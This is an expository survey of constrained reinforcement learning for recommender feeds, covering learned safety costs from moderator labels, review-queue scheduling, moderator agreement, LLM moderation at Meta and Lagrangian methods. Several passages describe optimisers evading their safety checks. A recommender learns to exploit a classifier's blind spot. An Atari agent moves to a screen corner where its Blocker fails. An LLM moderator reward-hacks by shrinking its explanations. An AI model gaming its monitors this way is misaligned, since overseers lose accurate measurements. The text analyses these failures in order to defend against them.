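| Robot circling between two boundaries | 45.3 | 36.4 | 1.9% | 890 |

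A few hundred to a few thousand labels is a modest number. But when the robot had to avoid small obstacles, it touched them so briefly that a label on a long segment revealed little about the cause, so the researchers again used single steps. One of these tasks took 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million labels. A person spending one second on each would need nearly 2,200 hours. Violations in a feed are rare and brief, which makes them more like touching an obstacle than breaking the speed limit.

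The learned cost function also worked on a different robot, a more encouraging result for platforms because they replace their recommenders often. The researchers learned the function with a simple robot that is easy to control, then used it without new labels to train a four-legged robot on the same task. In the obstacle task, the four-legged robot earned a reward of 1.20, against 1.45 when trained with the true cost, and its average cost was 37, under the limit of 40. Similarly, a platform could keep using a cost model through several changes of recommender if the model describes content independently of the policy that was running when reviewers labelled it.

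RLSF also uses novelty sampling to choose which trajectories to label. The software multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result as a code, so similar states usually share a code. A state is novel if its code has not yet appeared in the labelled data, and a trajectory goes to the evaluator if it contains enough novel states. The evaluator therefore gets fewer requests as the policy reaches fewer new states. In a test where each method had about 2,000 trajectories to label, novelty sampling worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those the network was least certain about.

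On a feed, novelty sampling would send an unfamiliar trend to reviewers quickly. It would miss a new violation that resembles old, harmless material, such as a dance clip whose caption contains a newly coined slur that the features do not capture. It also does not account for audience size, so a strange video with ten viewers would get the same priority for review as an equally strange one with ten million.

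### Does the learned cost err on the safe side?

Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost, provided that every label is correct and the labelled data include every kind of step. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so it never appears in a safe one. Its $d_g$ is therefore zero, its estimate is zero, and RLSF correctly assigns it a cost of 1. RLSF can make mistakes only on safe steps, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost.

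Both conditions fail on a real platform, but the system can tolerate some wrong labels. Suppose moderators overlook a certain kind of fraudulent advert 30% of the time. With 1,000 labels on single adverts, about 30% of the labels are wrong, but the advert still gets a cost of 1 because most are right. With only three labels, there is a 22% chance that two or more are wrong and the advert gets a cost of 0. If the guidelines describe the fraud so poorly that moderators overlook it 55% of the time, adding labels makes the wrong result more likely.

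A deeper problem is that the proof treats each step as either safe or unsafe. That suits a robot, which has either crossed a boundary or not. But a feed's cost model uses only a video's features, and videos with the same features can differ. Suppose 2% of car-crash compilations break the rules and the features don't show which. Even with correct labels on individual videos, the model will estimate a 0.98 probability that a compilation is safe. That is above the cut-off of one half, so the learned cost is zero. In the two-video feed from the previous section, the policy would then show only borderline videos, and the violating-view rate would be 20 times the limit. A feed should instead use the estimated probability of a violation as its safety cost, with no cut-off.

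The simulated robots were not perfectly safe either, even with perfect labels. The circling robot violated the constraint on 1.9% of steps when the limit was zero, compared with 0.4% for the best run of the algorithm that knew the true cost. A neural network only approximates the ideal estimate, and it produces a number even for unfamiliar states that the theorem may not cover.

When the learned cost is too high, the policy earns less reward than it could. Chirra and colleagues tried offsetting the excess by adding a fixed bonus to the cost limit, and reward rose in the one task where they tested it. The guarantee holds only if the bonus is no larger than the excess, which nobody knows in advance. They also describe a feedback loop in which a policy avoids steps that wrongly carry a high cost, so it stops producing the trajectories that would show those steps are harmless. If the pet-rescue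 videos drop out of the feed, for example, no later session can show reviewers that they were harmless. The researchers suspect that this loop contributed in one experiment, where a network trained only on recent labels left the policy too cautious.

### Two earlier systems

In *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, first presented at a conference in 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a recommender that learns its own constraint. The system shows a customer a picture of a shoe, reads the customer's written comment, and tries again. A classifier learns to predict whether a proposed shoe contradicts anything the customer has said so far. Its output is the cost, and a Lagrange multiplier weights this cost against the reward for coming close to the shoe the customer wants. The system also rejects proposals that the classifier rates as likely contradictions.

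On shoes that were not in the training data, the constraint raised the share of sessions that found the right shoe within ten attempts from 19% to 74%. Contradictions per session fell from 70 to 11, partly because sessions were shorter, but the average per attempt also fell, from about 2.6 to 1.0. A simpler version that tracked every stated attribute and matched shoes against the list reached 52% within ten attempts, so some of the gain came from learning the constraint. The customers were simulated, and each comment was true, immediate and about the shoe on the screen, whereas moderator labels arrive late, cover few items, and are sometimes wrong.

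*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes human intervention training, in which a person watches every action a program proposes and blocks the catastrophic ones before they happen. After enough examples, a classifier called the Blocker permanently takes over from the person. The researchers tested this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where the program must not let the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where the program must not shoot its own defences.

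Road Runner was harder. The program can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker was meant to prevent deaths on that level, and for 16 million frames it mostly did. Then the program learned to stand in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike anything in the training data, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower, though still above zero.

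In any recommender with a learned safety cost, a policy that maximises reward keeps trying variations and will favour engaging content whose safety cost the model underestimates. Moderators therefore have to keep labelling content after the cost model first looks accurate, especially the kinds of content that the policy has recently started to prefer.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the labels cost in human time:

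$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or a little over four hours of human review. Once the program had learned to avoid the danger zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

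For a feed where one view in a thousand breaks the rules, $\rho$ is 1,000. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per video, finding 120 violations among randomly chosen views takes about 333 hours. A platform also has many rules, and violations of most of them are much harder to recognise than a paddle near the edge of a screen. As the recommender gets safer, violations become rarer and the search takes longer. Random review is therefore a poor way to find violations, so the operator has to choose what people review.

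### Which posts should people review?

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives the fullest mathematical account of that choice. It models a platform where posts arrive, an AI makes a first judgement, and a limited number of people can check some of the results. The model does not include a recommender. The paper cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

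The system makes three kinds of decision:

- Removal: when a post arrives, the system keeps it up or takes it down on the AI model's estimate alone.
- Admission: the system either sends the post to the review queue or leaves the first judgement to stand.
- Scheduling: when a reviewer becomes free, the system picks which of the waiting posts comes next.

A review reveals exactly how harmful a post is, corrects the first judgement if it was wrong, and adds a label to the AI model's training data. The system gets labels only for the posts it sends to review, so it can't check its judgement of the rest. Labels also come late, because each post the system sends makes the others wait longer for review, which delays both their correction and their labels.

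In the model, each post has a type, which is everything the AI can observe about it, and a harm $c$ for every period it stays up. The harm is negative if the post is benign, in which case taking it down is the mistake. Before any review, the system can only choose the smaller of two expected losses:

$$r = \min\Big(\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]\Big)$$

The first is the loss per period from keeping posts of this type, and the second is the loss from removing them. If nobody reviews the post, the loss continues for the post's lifetime of $\ell$ periods and totals $r\ell$. If the system admits the post for review, the loss continues only until a reviewer reaches it.

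Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, weighs these against each other. It admits a post when

$$\beta\, r\, \ell \ge Q$$

where $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, with $K$ the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ the longest lifetime. Reviewers then take the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how quickly they can review each type.

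This example uses figures from one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, in which posts are either texts or videos and each has a harm of +1 or −1. Half of the texts are harmful, and texts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, and videos have a lifetime of 1,000 periods. For texts $r$ is 0.5, because keeping them all or removing them all would be wrong half the time. For videos it is 0.05, because removing them all is wrong only once in 20. With $\beta$ at about 0.0071, the left side of the rule is 35 for a text and 0.35 for a video. A text therefore joins the queue unless more than 35 texts are already there, and a video joins only if no other video is waiting. Reviewers spend most of their time on texts, because the AI's best guess about them is right only half the time and a mistake would last longer.

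A fixed threshold on the AI's score, which Lykouris and Weng describe as common practice, cannot respond to the queue in this way. It admits the same kinds of post for review whether uploads are few or many. They measure the difference by regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised plan that has the same reviewing capacity but no waiting within a period. In their example, one post arrives each period and the only reviewer finishes one every two periods. Regret is at least $r\ell/2$ if the AI decides everything alone. If every post goes to the reviewer, regret is still at least $r\ell/6$, because the queue grows without end and most posts expire before anyone sees them.

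Both bounds grow in proportion to $\ell$, whereas BACID's regret bound is of order $\sqrt{K\ell}$, so it only doubles if posts stay up four times as long. No fixed deterministic rule can improve on the square root, even with full knowledge of how harmful each type of post is. In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while policies that ignored the queue did worse the longer posts stayed up.

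### Why optimism gathers too few labels

BACID needs to know $r$ for every type, but a real system has to learn it from reviews. The usual advice in online learning is optimism. For each type, the system uses the highest value of $r$ that the data still allow, so types with few labels look worth reviewing. A review then either confirms the high value or lowers the estimate.

Lykouris and Weng show how this goes wrong in the example with texts and videos. Texts arrive first and fill the queue. When videos start to appear, the system has no labels for them, so it gives them the highest possible value, $r = 1$. The left side of the rule is then about 7, which lets at most eight videos wait at once. Usually 35 or more texts are waiting, and reviewers always take from the longer queue, so they never reach a video. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, they reviewed no videos. Without labels, the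 system's estimate of the average harm of a video stays at zero, so it leaves every video up, although 95% of them are harmful.

The optimistic rule values a review only by its effect on the post under review, and by that measure reviewers' time is better spent on texts. But a handful of labels on videos would also correct the decision on every later video, a benefit the rule does not count. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue that holds one post. A post enters it when the system cannot yet determine whether that type of post does more harm than good, and reviewers always take it first. In the same simulation, this version identified videos as harmful early on. A fixed team labeling posts for training would also produce the missing labels, but Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes reviewers when uploads surge and they are needed on the main queue.

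Real posts come in more than two types, so Lykouris and Weng have a third version of their algorithm that predicts harm from a post's features. A label on one post then informs the estimate for similar ones. This version measures congestion by counting waiting posts that take about equally long to review. One version of its regret bound does not depend on the number of types, but it grows somewhat faster with the lifetime $\ell$, in proportion to $\ell^{2/3}$.

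*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a related system in which a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a queue of experts. The system must learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It finds out whether an answer was right only if it passed the question on, and only after an expert has dealt with it. Moderation labels have the same two defects, although the system was tested on mathematical and medical questions, not on moderation.

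A simple average of past results is dangerous here. If the model is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, there is a 34% chance that the first three answers the experts check are all correct. The average is then 100%, so the system stops sending the experts questions at that level and gets no more labels that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that instead uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence. With their formula and a run of 50,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three give a lower bound of about 1%, so the experts keep checking. After 100 out of 100, the bound is 88%. The system sends a question to an expert when the expected loss from an error, under this pessimistic estimate, exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the delay the question adds for others.

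The algorithm's total regret after $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is now the number of confidence levels. Saketos and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that faces the same queue, a more realistic standard than Lykouris and Weng's plan with immediate reviews. In a moderation system, the confidence levels would be bands of a classifier's score. A cost model should assume the worst about bands with few labels until reviewers have checked enough items in them.

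### When the recommender decides who sees a post

In Lykouris and Weng's model, a post does the same harm in every period of its life. They describe this harm as the number of views multiplied by the harm per view, and acknowledge that holding it constant is a simplification. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) drops that assumption and schedules reviews when the harm from waiting depends on a post's uncertain and changing number of views. On a recommended feed, though, the recommendation policy itself largely determines how many people see a post before it is labeled.

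Unlike the queueing model, this lets the operator leave a post up but recommend it sparingly until someone has checked it. Take a video with a 2% chance of breaking the rules and a six-hour wait for review. The expected number of violating views before the review is 1,200 at 10,000 views an hour, but only 12 at 100 views an hour. However, the 98% of such videos that are harmless also spend those six hours with almost no audience, which may be most of their useful life if they cover news or a passing trend.

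A review is also more useful when the recommender would show the video often if it were cleared. In the two-video feed, a borderline video is watched for 15 seconds longer per view than an ordinary one, but the cost limit keeps it rare. Once a moderator clears one of these videos, its safety cost is zero and the policy can show it freely. If it then gets 100,000 views in place of ordinary videos, total watch time rises by about 417 hours. BACID ranks posts by the harm that a wrong decision would do. A review queue for a recommender should also count the engagement gained if a video is cleared, which depends on a policy that is still learning.

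The guarantees for BACID do not cover such a loop because they assume that the harm of each type of content stays the same, whereas a recommender that finds a gap in the cost model will send more views there. Ordering the review queue by views catches the problem when the policy suddenly favours one video. It is much less effective when the policy spreads the same undetected violation over thousands of videos with small audiences, because none of them rises far enough in the queue for a person to review it.

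## How reliable are moderators' judgements, and can AI stand in for them?

Extra labels improve a cost model only if moderators judge most items of a given kind correctly. Researchers usually test this by showing the same item to several people and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare, because two reviewers who approve almost everything will nearly always agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

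$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each flag 1% of videos and agree on 98.5% of them. They would agree on 98.02% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.24. When one of them flags a video, the other flags it only a quarter of the time.

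### Where reviewers disagree

The largest recent measurement comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They recruited 36 annotators to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's written policy. Overall kappa was 0.50, which researchers conventionally call moderate, but it varied widely by language and type of content:

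| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Adult content or not (average of eight languages) | 0.71 |
| Violent or non-violent, among hateful tweets (average of eight languages) | 0.67 |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral, in Turkish | 0.65 |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral, in English | 0.42 |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral, in Spanish | 0.36 |
| Scam or not (average of eight languages) | 0.25 |

The annotators agreed about scams on more than 97% of tweets, but kappa was lowest for scams because they are rare. Platform staff may do better, since they can train for months.

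In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million logged decisions by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political. In about one case in seven, moderators took opposite actions on the same item. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a disagreement is logged only if a second moderator looks at the item. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment and brigading, in which users of one community target another as a group, were also more common among disputed cases. All three depend on intent or context that the text may not show. Moderators seldom disagreed about spam or formatting.

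Many of the disputes began with a crude keyword filter. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. In 93% of cases where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the person directly reinstated what the bot had removed.

Clear rules help annotators agree, but only up to a point. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when annotators applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion of whether a post should stay up.

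### Random error, bias and disagreement about values

Low agreement can have several causes, and they affect a safety constraint differently.

Reviewers make some mistakes at random, for example by misreading a caption. These mostly cancel out in a cost model, given enough labels on similar items, but not when an operator measures a very low violating-view rate. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless videos, a feed with no violations appears to have a rate of 1%, ten times a limit of 0.1%. Requiring two out of three reviewers to agree cuts the false flags to about 0.03%, provided their mistakes are independent. Some of the disputes on Reddit look like errors of this kind: when one human moderator reversed another, the second had on average 51 more days of experience.

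Voting doesn't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share, and a high kappa doesn't rule one out. Meta estimates the violating-view rate, which it calls prevalence, from samples that reviewers label. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. The company attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. For example, if the true rate had stayed at 0.11% and reviewers had gone from recognising 60% of violations to 90%, the figures would have been nearly the same.

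If Instagram's recommender had had a limit of 0.08%, that change would have put it over the limit even though users saw the same content. The algorithm would then have raised the penalty on nudity to correct an increase that had not happened. An operator can avoid this by having newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample, then adjusting the limit to match. A change in the rules, such as Meta's loosening of its rules in January 2025, needs the same treatment because old labels reflect the old rules.

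Bias in moderation does more damage when it is related to engagement. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked the tweets in their study after five months and found about 80% of the hateful ones still online. In their main sample, the hateful tweets with the most early engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear, although a second sample did not clearly confirm this. A cost model trained on such a record would learn to assign a low cost to popular hateful tweets. The recommender is already rewarded for engagement, so the safety cost would do little to stop it from showing them.

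Reviewers sometimes disagree even when they all understand both the rule and the video. Suppose 40% of careful reviewers would remove a video and 60% would keep it. A majority vote gives it a safety cost of 0, the same as a harmless video. An operator could instead set the cost at 0.4, the share who object, but the limit would then control the expected number of objections, and five such videos would count the same as two that everyone would remove. That share also depends on who is on the panel. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the share more precise, so somebody has to decide whose judgement the limit should follow.

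### When violations are rare

Now suppose the reviewers are always right, and a classifier imitates them imperfectly. It catches 80% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless views (its false-positive rate). If 0.1% of views are violating, the share it flags is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.01079$$

or about 1.08% of views. Only 0.08% are real violations, so about 7% of its flags are right. An operator who treats every flag as a violation would put the violating-view rate at nearly eleven times its true value. A limit of 0.1% on flags would be out of reach even for a perfectly clean feed, unless the recommender also avoided nearly all the harmless videos that the classifier dislikes.

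If the operator knows both error rates, the true rate follows from the flagged share $f$:

$$\text{violating-view rate} = \frac{f - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.01079 - 0.01}{0.8 - 0.01} = 0.001$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works badly when the condition is much rarer than a false positive. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 1.1% when it is really 1%, the formula gives $-0.00021/0.789$, or about −0.03%. A rate can't be negative, so the operator at least knows something is wrong. If the operator instead believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the estimate is 0.23%, which is plausible but more than twice the true value.

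A direct human audit is a more efficient way to measure the overall rate of a rare harm than correcting a classifier. The correction requires a precise false-positive rate, and to measure one near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers have to check about 38,000 harmless views. Even then, the remaining uncertainty is as large as the violating-view rate itself. If they instead reviewed 38,000 views at random and counted the violations, they would estimate the violating-view rate at 0.1%, give or take 0.03 points.

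### How a recommender finds a cost model's errors

A classifier's error rates describe the feed they were measured on. Once the classifier supplies the safety cost, the recommender changes the feed in response, which changes the error rates too.

This happens even when the cost model is right on average. In the two-video feed described earlier, borderline videos earn more watch time than ordinary ones but have a 2% chance of breaking the rules, against 0.05%. Suppose the model rates half of the borderline videos at 1% and the other half at 3%. A policy that maximises watch time under a limit of 0.1% shows only the borderline videos rated 1%, because they use up less of the allowance for the same gain. By the model's estimates, they can fill 5.26% of views. But the model underestimates their risk, which is really 2%, so the true violating-view rate is 0.15%, 50% above the limit.

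A consistent blind spot is worse. Return to the classifier that catches 80% of violations, and suppose that the fifth it misses all use a coded slang it doesn't recognise. These videos hold people's attention and have no more predicted cost than a harmless one, so nothing in the objective discourages the policy from showing more of them. After some weeks of training, the feed might look like this:

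| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Views on violations the classifier can detect | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Views on violations it cannot detect | 0.02% | 0.49% |
| True violating-view rate | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Share of views flagged | 1.08% | 1.005% |
| Corrected estimate, using the old error rates | 0.10% | 0.006% |

The operator's estimate of the violation rate has fallen by 94% while the true rate has risen fivefold. The classifier hasn't changed, but it now catches 2% of the violations in the feed, because the policy has replaced most of the violations the classifier can detect with ones it can't.

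A small audit of 2,000 random views from the new feed would reveal this. Reviewers should find about ten violations, whereas under the corrected estimate they would probably find none. The sample has to come from what users are watching now. A sample from the review queue would miss the slang videos, since the classifier chooses what enters the queue, and an old sample would contain very few of them. Reviewers also shouldn't see the classifier's score, which might sway them. Even after adding their findings to the training labels, the operator has to repeat the audit for as long as the policy keeps learning.

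### Training a language model to moderate

Good labels are slow to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* reports that policy writers at Meta first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week, many of which need further rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

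The researchers at Meta tried to get more out of each label with reinforcement learning. Here the program that learns is the moderator, and no recommender is involved. A language model receives the written policy and a post, and produces an explanation, a yes-or-no label and a probability. For each post, it generates a group of answers. A scoring rule gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$, and training compares that with the rest of the group:

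$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. In tests on three real moderation tasks, a model trained this way on only a few hundred examples often matched or beat one trained to imitate tens of thousands of labelled examples. A platform that changes a rule could therefore have a usable classifier long before reviewers relabel a large dataset.

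When the reward depended mainly on getting the final label right, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and eventually contained little besides the answer. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because the model was making fewer statements that could be wrong. This is a form of reward hacking, which is also a risk for recommenders. The team responded by adding rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that applied the policy properly, as judged against a checklist.

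On one task, the extra rewards made an eight-billion-parameter model more accurate, but it still made many mistakes. It caught 71% of violations, up from 58%, and 54% of its flags were right, up from 43%. The test was small, so these figures are uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way.

Models that reason before they answer create another problem for a recommender that counts probabilities toward a limit. Such a model has usually reached a decision in its explanation before it gives a probability, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and is little help in telling a 2% risk from a 0.1% one. The researchers got more graded scores by averaging over about four separately generated explanations, or by asking the model for a first decision, then a check of the evidence, then a final decision. On one task, the second method raised the share of violations the model could catch from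 5% to 59%, with 90% of its flags correct in both cases.

Language models don't settle the cases that divide people. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each community's rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing earns about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and about 0.51 on cases where they had contradicted one another. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares two newer models that applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the two models reached different decisions, they tended to cite different rules. Judges of these disagreements preferred one model's choice of rules in 51% of cases, and agreed with one another only slightly on which model's decision was right (kappa 0.27). Replacing a panel of reviewers with one model makes the labels consistent,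 but only by applying one reading of the policy to everyone.

### Ranking posts by harm

AI models are better at ranking posts by likely harm than at deciding which ones break a rule. Tonneau and colleagues tested several hate speech classifiers on their dataset of tweets, only 0.29% of which were hateful. The classifiers could not catch most of the hateful tweets at any threshold without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1, a leading language model of late 2025, found most of the hateful tweets, but only a very small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The supervised classifiers confused hate with ordinary rudeness, which is far more common. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores.

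The ranking was still useful, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A reviewer of those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues combined the score with early engagement to decide which tweets people should review first. With Twitter's reported staffing, this order prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. For English, preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue.

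A ranking can also reorder the feed directly. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares the items in a list two at a time. An item gets a point each time the model picks it as the harmful one, and neither item gets a point if both seem harmless. The items with the most points go to the bottom of the list. The method needs no training on labelled data, but it worked best when the instructions included examples of harmful content.

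Oak and colleagues tested re-ranking on lists of 20 YouTube videos, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old. When half of the videos were harmful, 86.1% of the first five were harmless after re-ranking, compared with 78.7% when OpenAI's moderation classifier set the order. The size of the improvement over the original lists is harder to judge. When only 10% of the videos were harmful, a random order should make about 90% of the first five harmless, but the reported figure before re-ranking was 70.5%. The model raised it to 90.5%, roughly what a random order should give.

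Comparing videos in pairs also takes a lot of computation. A list of 20 contains 190 pairs, and the method compares each pair in both orders, so one list takes 380 queries. At Kuaishou's 400,000 requests a second, that would be 152 million queries a second. A platform could more plausibly score each video once and store the result. Scores would also suit a constraint better, because a limit on safety cost requires a measure of how harmful each video is. Pairwise comparisons only rank videos against each other, so the least harmful video in a list of 20 harmful ones would still come first.

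The model in this experiment read only the videos' text. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), professional reviewers labelled 1,500 videos for a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. Among the risky videos about death, injury or military conflict, 8% showed the risk only in the pictures. A text-based cost model would give those videos no safety cost, so a recommender could learn to show them without penalty.

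### Meta replaces reviewers with models

Meta has gone from testing AI reviewers to relying on them in about a year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes one early test in which language models beat both human reviewers and existing software at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports the company's March 2026 announcement that it would depend less on outside firms such as Accenture for moderation. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that later that year language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

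Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its models found more than twice as many posts soliciting sex as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Across its latest tests, Meta says, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods. People still write the policies and decide appeals over disabled accounts.

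Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account on November 25, 2026. As Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed.

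Both accounts could be true. Suppose humans make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the models make 25% fewer mistakes than humans on the 80% of posts in widely used languages but 35% more on the remaining 20%. The models would then make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but employees who handle the smaller languages would see moderation get worse. The employees are anonymous and give no error rates, and Meta gives only relative figures, which don't show how many mistakes remain. If the models improved on the classifier in the earlier example by the percentages Meta reports, they would catch 88% of violations and wrongly flag 0.87% of harmless views. About 9% of their flags would be right, up from 7%.

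For a recommender, the pattern of moderation mistakes may matter more than the number. A thousand human reviewers have different weaknesses, so a type of violation that one overlooks will often reach another who recognises it. A single model makes the same mistake every time, which the recommender can learn to exploit. It can also inherit biases that the reviewers share, because Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions. If the labels used for testing contain the same biases, the tests won't detect them.

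Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence, and its next reports will include the results. If similar models both supply the safety cost and estimate the violating-view rate, neither figure will include violations that the models can't recognise. Some of the reviewers whose work the models have taken over would be more useful auditing randomly sampled views than clearing the queue.

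## How does a recommender maximise engagement within a harm limit?

Once every video has a harm score, even an imperfect one, the operator can train the recommender to maximise engagement within the limit. There are too many possible policies to check one by one, so most algorithms penalise violations and adjust the penalty until the feed meets the limit.

### The multiplier as a price

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected safety cost. The Lagrangian combines the two, using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

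$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The best permitted policy is the one that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ when an opponent picks $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent does best with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r$.

Algorithms reverse the order. They fix $\lambda$ first and look for the policy with the highest $\mathcal{L}$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. Call the result $D(\lambda)$. It can never be lower than the reward of the best permitted policy, because for that policy $J_c \le d$, so the second term of $\mathcal{L}$ subtracts nothing. The lowest value of $D$ gives the tightest bound. For a given policy, $\mathcal{L}$ changes with $\lambda$ at the rate $d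 - J_c(\pi)$, so to lower $D$ the algorithm moves $\lambda$ the opposite way:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises when the feed's harm exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it. It cannot go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward violations.

In the two-video feed from earlier, an ordinary video earns 30 seconds and has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules, while a borderline one earns 45 seconds and has a 2% chance. The limit is 0.1% of views. Per view, $\mathcal{L}$ is $30 + 0.0005\lambda$ for a feed of ordinary videos and $45 - 0.019\lambda$ for a feed of borderline ones, and $D$ is the larger of the two. $D$ is lowest where the lines cross, at a $\lambda$ of about 769, and its value there, 30.38 seconds, equals what the best permitted mix earns.

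### When the price gives the right answer

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the lowest value of $D$ always equals the reward of the best permitted policy if two conditions hold. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must stay strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The all-ordinary feed, at 0.05%, satisfies the second condition.

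The proof mixes policies by representing each one as the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Any weighted average of two such representations also describes a policy, so every compromise between two policies is available. A recommender that must always show the same kind of video cannot make these compromises. Its best permitted policy achieves 30 seconds, while the minimum of $D$ is still 30.38.

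A neural network can only approximate most policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the approximation is close. But small errors can build up over a session: an error of $\epsilon$ in the probabilities of showing each video can shift the shares of time by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\epsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $100\epsilon$ when it is 0.99.

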